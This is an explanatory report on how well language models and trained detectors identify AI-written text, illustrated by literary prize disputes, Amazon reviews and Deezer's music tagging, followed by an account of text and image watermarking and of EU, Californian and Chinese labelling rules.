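Until recently, researchers considered it unreliable to ask a chatbot whether an AI wrote a text. Desai and colleagues tested the method on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and web pages. They gave each model one document at a time, with the same instructions, no examples and no web access. The model listed its observations with quotations, weighed them, and then estimated separately the AI's share of the ideas and of the prose, from 0 to 1. Desai and colleagues counted a share of 0.5 or more as AI.

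People alone produced 11,689 of the documents, and AI alone produced 16,149. In another 8,539, an AI wrote, rewrote or polished a person's ideas. In the remaining 50, people put an AI's ideas into their own words. Desai and colleagues calculated false-positive rates from 9,687 of the human documents, leaving out non-English texts and texts they doubted were written by people. The table shows how well each system judged the prose.

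| System | Human texts wrongly flagged | Fully AI texts caught | AI prose with human ideas caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 0.00% | 96.7% | not scored |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 0.01% | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.10% | 98.9% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.10% | 98.6% | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open model) | 2.15% | 93.4% | 62.5% |
| ProseLens (trained detector) | 0.03% | 93.9% | 45.7% |

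Carbon flagged one human text and Pangram none, but Desai and colleagues caution that errors this rare cannot show which system is better. Carbon's rates give a d′ of about 5.6, compared with 3.2 for the five people who write with chatbots in the study by Russell and colleagues, though those readers judged different texts. One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs, which supplied free use of its detector. That could have biased the results towards Pangram, but the main finding is that general models now do as well. General models can also be much cheaper, as checking 1,000 documents at standard prices cost $27 with Sol and $376 with Pangram.

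The wording of the question affected accuracy on ideas much more than accuracy on prose. Desai and colleagues compared a bare question with their full instructions on about 5,500 documents. With the full instructions, Sol's accuracy on ideas rose from 85% to 97%, mainly because it attributed fewer human ideas to AI. Its accuracy on prose rose from 88% to 90%.

The researchers gave 860 of the documents to 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. They counted an answer as correct only if the model identified whether the ideas and the prose each came from a human or an AI, and they gave the four possible combinations equal weight. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 27%, barely above the 25% a model would score by always giving the same answer. GPT-5.2 scored 59% in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 91% in November 2026. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 63%. Scores had a correlation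 of 0.94 with general ability across the 61 models rated on a standard index of AI capabilities.

Every model judged the same documents, so the improvement must come from the models. The evidence that Fable 5.2 used in 2026 was already in the texts when GPT-4o judged them, but GPT-4o failed to use it and did little better than guessing. The 91% is less exact than it looks because a quarter of the score comes from the 50 documents with AI ideas in human prose, and results on those varied widely. Fable 5.2 judged the ideas correctly in 98% of them, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon, another leading model, did so in only 30%.

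The models might have seen the public datasets in training, so Desai and colleagues also tried newer material. On 200 stories published after two of the models were trained, accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction. They also checked whether the models were relying on dates in the texts, since a text from before 2022 is unlikely to be AI-made. When they changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, none of the three leading models they tested changed more than four of its verdicts on either question.

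The same models can often identify which company's AI wrote a text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Fable 5.2 named the right company for nearly all the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35% of the others. It almost never named the exact model if that model was released in 2026, and usually named an older one from the same company instead. A company's models seem to keep a similar style from one version to the next, which may help detectors work on text from new releases.

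Models can also recognise a person's writing if they are familiar with the writer. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although the organisers had never made the names public. But Opus 5.5 correctly named fewer than 2% of the writers it labelled as completely unfamiliar.

### Non-native writers since 2023

The bias against English learners that Liang and colleagues found is much smaller in the best current detectors. Emi and Spero reported in 2024 that their detector had none, but their own company ran that test. The corpus that Desai and colleagues used offers a better check because it contains 657 essays by people learning English. Pangram 4.1 was right about 99.9% of all the human documents, which leaves at most 17 errors. Even if all 17 were learners' essays, Pangram would have flagged fewer than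 3% of the learners, while the detectors that Liang and colleagues tested in 2023 flagged more than half.

Other detectors may still have the problem. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI checks to schools, reported significantly more false flags for non-native writers only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The same paper mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI. In May 2026, Pangram (2026) listed fewer false positives on non-native English among the improvements in version 3.3, so the previous version still produced some. Pangram also acknowledged slightly more false positives on human writing translated with Google Translate.

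A detector's score can change with a text's style even when the author stays the same. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents from a professional editing service, before and after editing. Some detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others a higher one, and the shift was large enough to matter in practice for seven of the 13. The results for Pangram do not transfer to another product, so a university would need to know how its own detector scores its own students' writing.

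### When a person and an AI share the work

The labels "human" and "AI" don't fit work that both contributed to. Suppose one student writes an essay and has a chatbot correct the grammar, while another gets the argument from a chatbot and writes it up alone. A detector that examines prose may flag the first essay and clear the second, although many teachers would think the second student had done less of the work.

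Even the leading models missed nearly a fifth of the documents in which an AI had written up or polished a person's ideas. Some of these misses are due more to the study's definition of AI prose than to the detectors. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, and in one dataset the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. The researchers did not score Pangram on these documents because it calls a text AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing.

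Flagging human writing as AI can be a more serious error than missing AI text. For *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) collected 400 Arabic articles that people had published in 2020 or earlier. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of them. The researchers then had ten language models polish about 10% of each article without changing its meaning. For two of the models, Originality.ai flagged 88% of the polished articles. Those flags are correct if the detector is meant to show whether an AI touched the text, but a reader who sees the label "AI" will probably think that a machine wrote the article.

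*LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (2024) found that mainstream detectors also did poorly on human text that an AI had revised. Training them on such texts made them better at recognising mixed authorship but slightly less accurate on pure AI text.

Several detectors now have a third label, "mixed", which has a higher false-positive rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both detectors almost never labeled these essays "AI". Counting "mixed" as a sign of AI use and accepting GPTZero's less confident verdicts raised its false-positive rate about tenfold. Counting "mixed" also raised Pangram's rate considerably. An admissions office would therefore have to choose between missing applicants who had some AI help and suspecting more who had none.

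Detectors also struggle to identify which parts of a text AI wrote. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) tested Pangram 4.1 on a 2024 journal article that openly included passages by ChatGPT. Pangram rated the article 93% human and confidently placed some of the ChatGPT passages in human segments. In other trials, unchanged sentences received a different label when the text around them changed. The paper does not present these trials as an error rate, but they fit the way Pangram works. It scores each segment of a text, so a sentence's label depends on the sentences around it.

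Rules that allow some AI help are therefore hard to check. For example, a conference might let reviewers use AI to polish their reviews but not to write them. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews* concludes that nobody can currently enforce such a rule.

### News articles that only a detector has labelled

Researchers can trust the "human" label on a text from before ChatGPT but often not on a recent one, so some use a detector's classification as the label. Desai and colleagues used Pangram 4.1 to label 1,000 American news and opinion articles published on 10 and 11 November 2026, after the release of every model they tested. It classified 188 of the articles as AI and 812 as human.

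Carbon agreed with Pangram on 95.5% of the articles, but it flagged only 78% of those Pangram classified as AI, compared with 97% of the fully AI texts in the main test. Fable 5.2 flagged 95% of the articles Pangram classified as AI. One of OpenAI's models flagged all of them, along with 5% of the articles Pangram classified as human. The estimated share of articles written by AI was about 15% with Carbon, 19% with Pangram and 23% with the OpenAI model, and the true share is unknown.

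Desai and colleagues suggest that some of the articles may come from models too new for the detectors to recognize. Mixed authorship could also explain part of the disagreement, since a journalist may write a story and have an AI edit it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports a similar gap between older detectors. GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had classified as AI, but disagreed with Pangram on only ten of 500 that Pangram had classified as human.

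A detector can be almost perfect on known texts and still leave the share of AI writing in today's news uncertain by several percentage points. Agreement between two detectors does not remove this uncertainty, because both may have learned the same habits of older models and may miss the same habits in newer ones.

### Short texts, other languages and unfamiliar writing

A short text gives a detector less evidence. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a 2025 working paper by Jabarian and Imas, compares three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an open one. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the paper found that Pangram made essentially no errors on medium-length and long passages. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that all three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words.

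In theory, detectors should be much less accurate on short texts. The documents in the test by Desai and colleagues averaged 751 words. If each word adds the same amount of independent evidence, d′ is proportional to the square root of the text's length, so a detector with a d′ of 5.6 on 751 words would have one of about 1.4 on 50. On an equal mix of human and AI texts, it would be right about three times in four. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests why a detector that is excellent on essays may be of little use on a single product review or chat message.

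Detection also depends on language. In the tests for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English AI texts and the open detector caught 36%. Pangram found many texts that the open detector missed, so the open detector's low score was another case of a detector failing to pick up signs that were present in the text.

Classifiers also tend to do well on the kinds of text they trained on and worse on others. In *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, Thorat (2026) attributes this to overfitting, in which a program learns the peculiarities of its training data along with the general difference between human and AI writing. GPTZero's trouble with ELIZA's transcripts fits this pattern.

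Developers retrain their detectors as new language models appear. Pangram's notes on version 3.3 mention better detection of Claude 4.7 and of GPT-5.4 and later models, which implies that the previous version missed more of their output. Pangram released version 4 two months later. An accuracy figure therefore applies only to the version tested. Epoch AI points out that companies can replace a version without telling anyone, so a school that relied on a test from the spring may be using a different version by the autumn.

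Users can also ask for a different style. When Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors instead of answering a plain request, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest, and each detector missed about a quarter of those imitations. If "mixed" verdicts count as detections, Pangram missed only 6% of the passages. Epoch AI tried only one simple method, so people who work hard at evading detection probably succeed more often.

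None of the imitations made Pangram or GPTZero more likely to label human writing as AI, because the companies set their cutoffs to avoid false positives. A flag from such a detector is therefore strong evidence that an AI wrote a long English text, but a "human" result is much weaker evidence that a person wrote it.

### Images, video and audio

Detectors of synthetic images, video and sound are mostly trained classifiers, and they have the same trouble with unfamiliar generators. A classifier that has learned the traces left by one face generator may find none in the output of another that works differently. Social media platforms also compress and resize files, which can erase the fine detail a classifier relies on.

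In 2025, researchers published Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of images, videos and recordings that had circulated online in 2024, many of them on social media. They used it to test open-source detectors that had done well on older benchmarks, and the area under the ROC curve fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A fall of that size brings a nearly perfect detector close to chance. The older benchmarks had mostly measured how well the detectors recognised a particular collection of fakes.

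Commercial detectors did better on the same material, as did open ones after further training on it, but neither matched human forensic analysts. Generators and detectors have changed since 2024, so the percentages do not describe current products, but they show why a buyer should ask for results on recent files from the platforms where the detector will be used and from generators it was not trained on.

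## Detection in everyday use

Researchers who test detectors know where each text came from, but in everyday disputes often only the author knows, and the author is under suspicion. In 2026, the organisers of two literary prizes had to decide whether their winners had used AI. Reviewers on Amazon made the same judgment about books, as did a music streaming service about tens of thousands of tracks a day.

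### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, for unpublished fiction, drew more than 7,800 entries, and at least seven people read each winning story. The literary magazine Granta published the five regional winners online in May, including "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir.

On 18 May, the writer Nabeel Qureshi said on X that ChatGPT had written Nazir's story, citing its many "not X, not Y, but Z" sentences. Another user ran the story through Pangram's detector, which classified all of it as AI-generated. Pangram then checked every regional winner since 2012 and reported strong signs of AI in three of the five from 2026 and one of the five from 2025. It found none in earlier years, according to Scroll.in.

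Granta asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude whether the story was AI-generated. In a statement, Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), quoted Claude's conclusion that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". But Claude also pointed to a few passages it considered too oddly specific for a model, and suggested that a person might have written a core that an AI then elaborated. Rausing acknowledged that AI bias might have shaped the accusations and that the truth might never be known.

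Many people mocked Granta for asking a chatbot, Claude, whether a text was AI-written. Desai and colleagues call this "just a few months early", because the best models of late 2026 match trained detectors. But Claude's answer described mixed authorship, which even those models often miss. The reasons Claude gave may also have been unreliable, as GPT-5's sometimes were in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

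The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, relied on the writers instead. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, its director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), said that giving unpublished work to an AI checker would raise problems of consent and ownership. This was a good reason not to screen the entries, but a weaker one not to check the winning stories, which Granta had already published.

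In June, Farook announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that the foundation had interviewed all the regional winners, examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and concluded that none had used AI to write their stories. Nazir then won the overall prize. According to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), he said he had written six or seven drafts, often dictating to his phone and polishing each line before going on to the next.

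### Why no test could settle the dispute

A Pangram score of 88% means that the detector classified 88% of a story's segments as AI-written, not that the story has an 88% chance of being AI-generated. Nobody knows how often the detector wrongly flags stories of this kind or how many entrants use AI, so nobody can say how likely a flagged story is to be AI-written.

The older winners provide a partial check, because stories from before ChatGPT are certainly human. Pangram flagged none of the winners from 2012 to 2024, which is about 65 stories if there were five regional winners every year. A detector that wrongly flagged 4.5% of such stories would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 65. Recent human stories might also differ from older ones, for instance because their writers dictate them or have absorbed habits from the AI text they read.

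The foundation relied on a review of drafts and interviews, but nobody has measured how often such reviews clear writers who used AI or fail to clear writers who didn't. The public couldn't inspect the drafts, so people had to choose between trusting the foundation and trusting a detector.

People kept looking for evidence, some of it irrelevant. Lovelace reports in *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence* that the detector Hive Moderation rated Nazir's photograph 99.9% likely to be AI-generated. Even if the rating is right, someone can use AI on a portrait without using it on a story.

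The consequences are easier to establish. The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026) reports that Granta ended a partnership of more than ten years with the prize, and that the foundation postponed the opening of the 2027 competition from autumn to January. Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) notes that people ran all the winning stories since 2012 through a detector without their authors' permission.

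### A second prize and a forensic examination

In October 2026, The Atlantic reported that the AI detector Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the story with which the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing. The prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, heard about the allegation on a Friday and the article appeared that Sunday, according to the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026).

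The Caine Prize's organisers spent a month investigating and published more detail than the Commonwealth Foundation had. The prize's *Press* page describes interviews with the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of four Word documents, which recorded up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The author and publisher also documented how the story developed between April and June 2025, including long correspondence with the poet whose work inspired it. The organisers found no evidence of AI use and let the award stand.

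This record makes it less plausible that Kundizeza simply asked a chatbot for a story, but it doesn't rule out AI help. Editing time shows how long someone worked on a file, but not where each sentence came from. Universities could ask students for similar evidence, but few could spend a month and hire a forensic investigator for each disputed essay.

The Atlantic defended its article by noting that Pangram had classified all 25 previous winners as entirely human, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). Including the older Commonwealth winners, about 90 stories went unflagged, which is still consistent with a false-positive rate of about 3%.

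If both investigations were right, Pangram wrongly flagged four of about 100 prizewinning stories, far more than we would expect from its record on known texts. Four independent mistakes would be unlikely, so the stories would probably share some feature that misleads the detector. If Pangram was right, two organisations wrongly cleared four stories. The published evidence fits either account, or a mixture of the two, so we can't use these disputes to judge how accurate Pangram is.

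In September, the organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, investigated a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien and dropped it from their longlist. Orélien denies using AI.

### Readers who call books AI-generated

Most suspicion that a text is AI-generated never leads to an investigation. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) studied such suspicion in Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books in eight categories. Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews in early 2026 and had GPT-5.2 rate how strongly each one alleged that an AI had written the book. A second model and a human check agreed closely with these ratings.

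Only 38 of the reviews (4.4%) passed the threshold for an accusation. Among reviews of books about generative AI, the share was 35% (13 of 37), and all 13 were about three titles. In every other category it was below 6%. Because Dibia deliberately collected the most prominent negative reviews, these rates don't describe readers in general.

Two of the 38 turned out not to accuse an AI at all. The other 36 gave the following main reasons:

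| Main reason for suspecting AI | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Prose style, such as many em dashes | 8 |
| No reason given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as faulty images | 4 |
| An author who seems not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's earlier work | 1 |

Other people could check some of these claims, such as claims about whether an author exists. Most of the rest are complaints about quality that blame AI. Some reviewers treated bad grammar as a sign of AI, but the skilled readers in the study by Russell and colleagues expected AI text to be grammatically perfect.

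Among reviews that strongly criticised a book as shallow, 13% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4% if it was about gardening, history or self-help. Readers of AI books may think of AI authorship more readily, or those books may contain more AI-generated text. The second explanation has some support, since self-published books attracted more suspicion than those from established publishers.

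Suspicion did not seem to hurt the books much. Those with at least one accusation had a median bestseller rank of 5.5 in their category, compared with 7 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. In the most extreme case, half of the 18 critical reviews that Dibia collected for *The ChatGPT Millionaire* alleged AI authorship, yet the book averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 ratings and reviews. But Dibia looked only at bestsellers, so a book that suspicion had kept off the lists would not appear in the data.

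Dibia makes no claim about which books an AI wrote, and running a detector on them would not have established this. The paper cites research in which leading detectors flagged 97% of the literary prose that models wrote from plain prompts, but only 3% of the prose from a model trained further on an author's works.

### Genuine work dismissed as AI

Two of the Amazon accusations are certainly wrong, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The reviewers, writing in 2024 and 2025, said the books read like the work of an AI or ChatGPT. They had apparently started using "AI-generated" to mean formulaic.

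The human author of a newer book can't use its publication date to show that a person wrote it. Readers who judge by style will suspect anyone whose writing is formulaic, and some genres require a formula. Dibia found that all six accusations in the computer security category concerned guides to certification exams, which have to follow the published exam objectives. Kejera's essay discusses the charge that prizewinning Commonwealth stories follow a postcolonial formula. If they do, an AI trained on many of them could produce similar stories, and a reader could mistake either kind for the other.

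Wrong accusations can also affect some groups more than others. NPR notes that all the writers accused in the year's prize disputes were nonwhite, and Wakatama calls the accusations racist. NPR also reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English. But people still choose which texts to check, and if they ran an unbiased detector mainly on African and Caribbean writers, most of its false accusations would still fall on those writers.

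Being cleared may not fully restore an author's reputation. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe the Pangram score and treat anyone who disputes it as "anti-tech". *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Kundizeza also had to answer the suggestion that the winning story was too different from his earlier work. He replied that writers change styles and improve over the years. Judging a story by its similarity to the author's earlier work makes writers who improve look more suspicious.

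### Deezer's labels for AI music

Deezer, a French music streaming service, runs a detector on uploads. In 2025 it began tagging fully AI-generated tracks and keeping them out of its recommendations. By October 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million tracks and tagged over 14 million albums, according to a company announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Jesper Wendel, 2026). Deezer also plans to let listeners hide AI music from their search results by the end of the year.

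Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, and in July they made up more than half of daily uploads for the first time (Belfiore 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). Yet they account for only 1–3% of streams. The base rate is therefore about 50% for a new upload but perhaps 2% for a song someone is playing. A detector that caught 97% of AI tracks and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones would be right in about 99% of its flags on uploads, but in only about two thirds of its flags on songs as people play them.

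Listeners seem to notice little of the AI-generated music they hear. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, in a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. According to Deezer's internal data, 57% of users do have some. If both figures describe the same people, at least 31% of users have AI music without realising it. This is evidence about what people notice while listening, not about how well they would do if asked to judge a track.

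Deezer's figures show how much AI music its detector finds, but not how much it misses or how many human tracks it tags by mistake. If about 90,000 human tracks also arrive each day, then at a false-positive rate of 0.1% Deezer would mislabel about 90 a day, or more than 30,000 a year, and drop them from its recommendations. To measure the error rates, Deezer could have outsiders submit tracks of known origin and publish the results.

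The labels also cover less than the public wants. In the survey, 80% of respondents wanted labels on AI-assisted music as well as fully AI-generated music. If Deezer labelled both, it would have to decide how much AI help counts, a difficulty that detectors of AI-polished text also face.

### How both sides adapt

Signs of AI writing become less useful once people agree on them. NPR mentions videos and articles that warn readers about em dashes, the word "delve" and sentences of the form "it's not about X, it's about Y". Someone who wants to pass off AI text can ask the model to avoid all three. Human writers who like em dashes may keep using them, so suspicion will increasingly fall on people who wrote their own text.

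Detectors that anyone can use have a similar weakness. A cheat can run several versions of a story through Pangram and submit one that passes. People who upload music to Deezer can see which of their tracks it tags as AI-generated and change later ones to avoid the tag, although Deezer can update its detector in response.

Prize organisers are asking for more evidence about the writing process. For 2027, the Caine Prize will require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers, give judges guidance on raising concerns, and publish its procedure for reviewing them. The Commonwealth Foundation has begun talks with other organisations about using AI checkers. Organisers can't tell from a declaration alone whether a writer is lying, but it gives them clear grounds to withdraw an award if evidence emerges later.

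Writers now have a reason to keep their drafts, which takes honest writers almost no effort. But as organisers rely more on drafts, dishonest entrants will have more reason to fake them. An AI can write rough versions and notes as well as a finished story, and a patient person can type them out over several weeks, so a file history is most convincing when the writer didn't expect anyone to ask for it.

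## Watermarks, provenance records and disclosure law

The organisers of the literary prizes had to use drafts and interviews to work out where a story had come from. The company that runs a generator knows the source when it produces the text, and can hide a signal, called a watermark, in the output so that others can check later. A watermark doesn't rely on AI text differing in style from human text, so it could keep working after people and ordinary detectors can no longer tell the two apart. European law has required companies to mark AI output since 2 August 2026, but a mark helps only if the company adds it and it survives until someone checks.

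### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described the simplest scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the generator chooses each word, a program uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary at random into two halves, one of them favoured. The generator then becomes somewhat more likely to choose a favoured word. The split changes with every word, so no word is always favoured and a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can repeat the splits and count the favoured words.

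People who don't know the key will choose favoured words about half the time. In a text of 200 words, we would expect 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. Suppose the detector finds 130. Then

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4.24

A human text would score this high by luck about once in 90,000 times. Longer texts give much stronger evidence, even if the share of favoured words stays at 65%:

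| Words | Favoured words expected by chance | Favoured words found | z | Chance of this in a human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 26 | 1.90 | 1 in 35 |
| 100 | 50 | 65 | 3.00 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 100 | 130 | 4.24 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 200 | 260 | 6.00 | 1 in a billion |

These false-positive rates are calculated mathematically, whereas the makers of an ordinary detector have to estimate its rate from samples of human writing, and the estimate may be wrong for writers unlike those in the samples. A watermark's splits are random, so a non-native speaker or an author of formulaic thrillers is no more likely than anyone else to choose words from the favoured half, as long as the detector counts repeated phrases only once. Even so, a platform that checked 10 million human texts a day with a cutoff of 4.24 would wrongly flag about 110 of them, so it would need a higher cutoff.

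Favouring half the vocabulary changes what the generator writes. Newer schemes change only the source of the randomness. In SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, the model draws several candidate words from its usual probabilities, and the candidates compete in a knockout tournament. The key and the preceding words determine each candidate's random scores, and the candidate with the higher score wins each match. Averaged over all possible keys, each word wins as often as the model would otherwise have chosen it. But words in watermarked text tend to have high scores, which the key holder can check.

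Anthropic uses a version of this method for its Claude models. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" could come next, so the key can determine which is used. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the key can't influence the next word. Factual passages and code therefore carry weaker marks than essays or stories.

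*The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a dispute over whether watermarks make AI writing worse. Some critics say watermarks must do so because they influence word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, replies that quality suffers only in very short texts. Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no significant difference in user ratings. Anthropic reports that people in a controlled study saw no difference in quality when they compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side.

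Editing weakens the mark. If someone replaces half the words in the 200-word example, about half of the new words will be favoured by chance, so the count falls from 130 to about 115 and z falls to 2.12, a score that about one in 59 human texts would reach. The real drop would be larger because each split depends on the preceding word, so replacing a word also spoils the evidence from the next one. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely but that rewriting every word will.

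### Marks in images, sound and files

Google also uses the name SynthID for its image and audio watermarks. For images, it trained two neural networks together, one to make tiny changes to the pixels and the other to recognise them, even after cropping or compression. For audio, a program turns the sound into a spectrogram (a picture of its frequencies over time), marks the picture and converts it back into sound.

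These watermarks survive ordinary handling better than deliberate attempts to remove them. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a program that strips watermarks from images without information about how they were added. They reported that it removed Google's SynthID watermark from most of the images they tested, but Google disputed this.

A provenance record is a note attached to a file that states where the file came from and sometimes how it was edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and camera makers and photo-editing software use it. The company that creates the file adds a cryptographic signature that lets anyone check whether the file or the note has since changed. A valid record is therefore much harder to fake than an ordinary caption.

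But a provenance record is easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the things that can remove one. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA record intact, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and only in the description. In a larger audit that year by the publication Indicator, platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts. Both tests checked only what platforms showed viewers, so some platforms may have received a mark and ignored it, which leaves viewers as uninformed as if the mark had been lost.

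### The European Union's rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form and make sure people can check for the marks. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

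The rules took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period has now ended, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities are only starting to enforce the rules. According to *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), Poland's AI office opened on 28 October and is the first of its kind in the EU.

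The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out practical details. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply with the law. By the end of July, the European Commission had counted about 190 signatories. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the section for providers, according to Search Engine Journal.

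The code requires images, audio, video and text inside files such as PDFs to carry both a signed record and an invisible watermark. Text in a chat window can't carry a record, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, needs no mark. Most product reviews, text messages and social media posts are shorter than this, and ordinary detectors also do worst on short texts.

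Signatories must offer detectors for their own marks, usually for free. Because text watermarks are less reliable, companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. Anthropic does this for now, so a newspaper or university can apply for access, but an ordinary reader can't use the detector to check whether an article came from Claude. Anyone can use Anthropic's tool for checking files.

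Under the code, marks must survive compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and even printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible. The code sets no maximum error rate, and companies test their own marks until regulators recognise common benchmarks. Companies' detectors also don't yet work together. According to the law firm Freshfields, an earlier draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video. In the final version, such a mark is one of several ways to connect the detectors, and signatories have until 2 February 2027 to choose one. Until then, someone with an image of unknown origin may have to try one company's detector after another.

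Under guidelines the European Commission (2026) published in July, correcting grammar doesn't trigger the marking duty, but summarising or substantially rewriting a text does. A publisher doesn't have to label an AI-generated fantasy novel, but an author who self-publishes an unreviewed AI-generated book about climate change does. The labelling duty would therefore not have settled the disputes over prizewinning stories. A watermark might have settled them if the writers had used a model that added one and the organisers had been able to check for it.

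### California's and China's rules

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible label, and offer a free detection tool. The law doesn't cover text. An amendment in October 2025 moved the start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's. From 2027, it also requires large online platforms to look for provenance data and show it to users, and bars them from knowingly removing it. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks.

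China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must put a hidden label in a file's metadata and, in many cases, a visible or audible label on the content itself. People who post AI-generated content must declare it. A service may omit the visible label if a user asks, but it must explain that the user is then responsible for labelling, and it must keep a log for at least six months.

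China also tells platforms how to handle content without a mark. If a file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must label it as such. If there is no metadata but the user declares AI use, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI.

| | European Union | California | China |
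|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark output | Providers of generative AI | Providers with over a million monthly users | AI services |
| What they must mark | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video |
| Who must disclose visibly | Professional users, for deepfakes and some public-interest text | Nobody, but providers must offer users a visible label | AI services in many cases, and users who post AI content |
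| What happens to unmarked content | No special status | No special status | Platforms label it if they find signs of AI |

With its "suspected" label, China is in effect using detectors to enforce its rules, so the label, like Deezer's tags, will sometimes be applied to work people made themselves. The word "suspected" accurately reflects this uncertainty, but viewers may not read it as a probability.

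### What poor human accuracy does and doesn't justify

Supporters of disclosure duties often cite evidence that people can't recognise AI output. The code gives this as a reason for marking, and the Commission uses it to interpret the law. A provider doesn't have to tell people they are talking to an AI if this is obvious. Because people find it increasingly hard to know, the guidelines limit this exception to cases in which an average user would have almost no doubt. A chatbot must also say that it is an AI when someone asks. A company that offered the public something like GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt, without telling them it was an AI, would break the disclosure rule.

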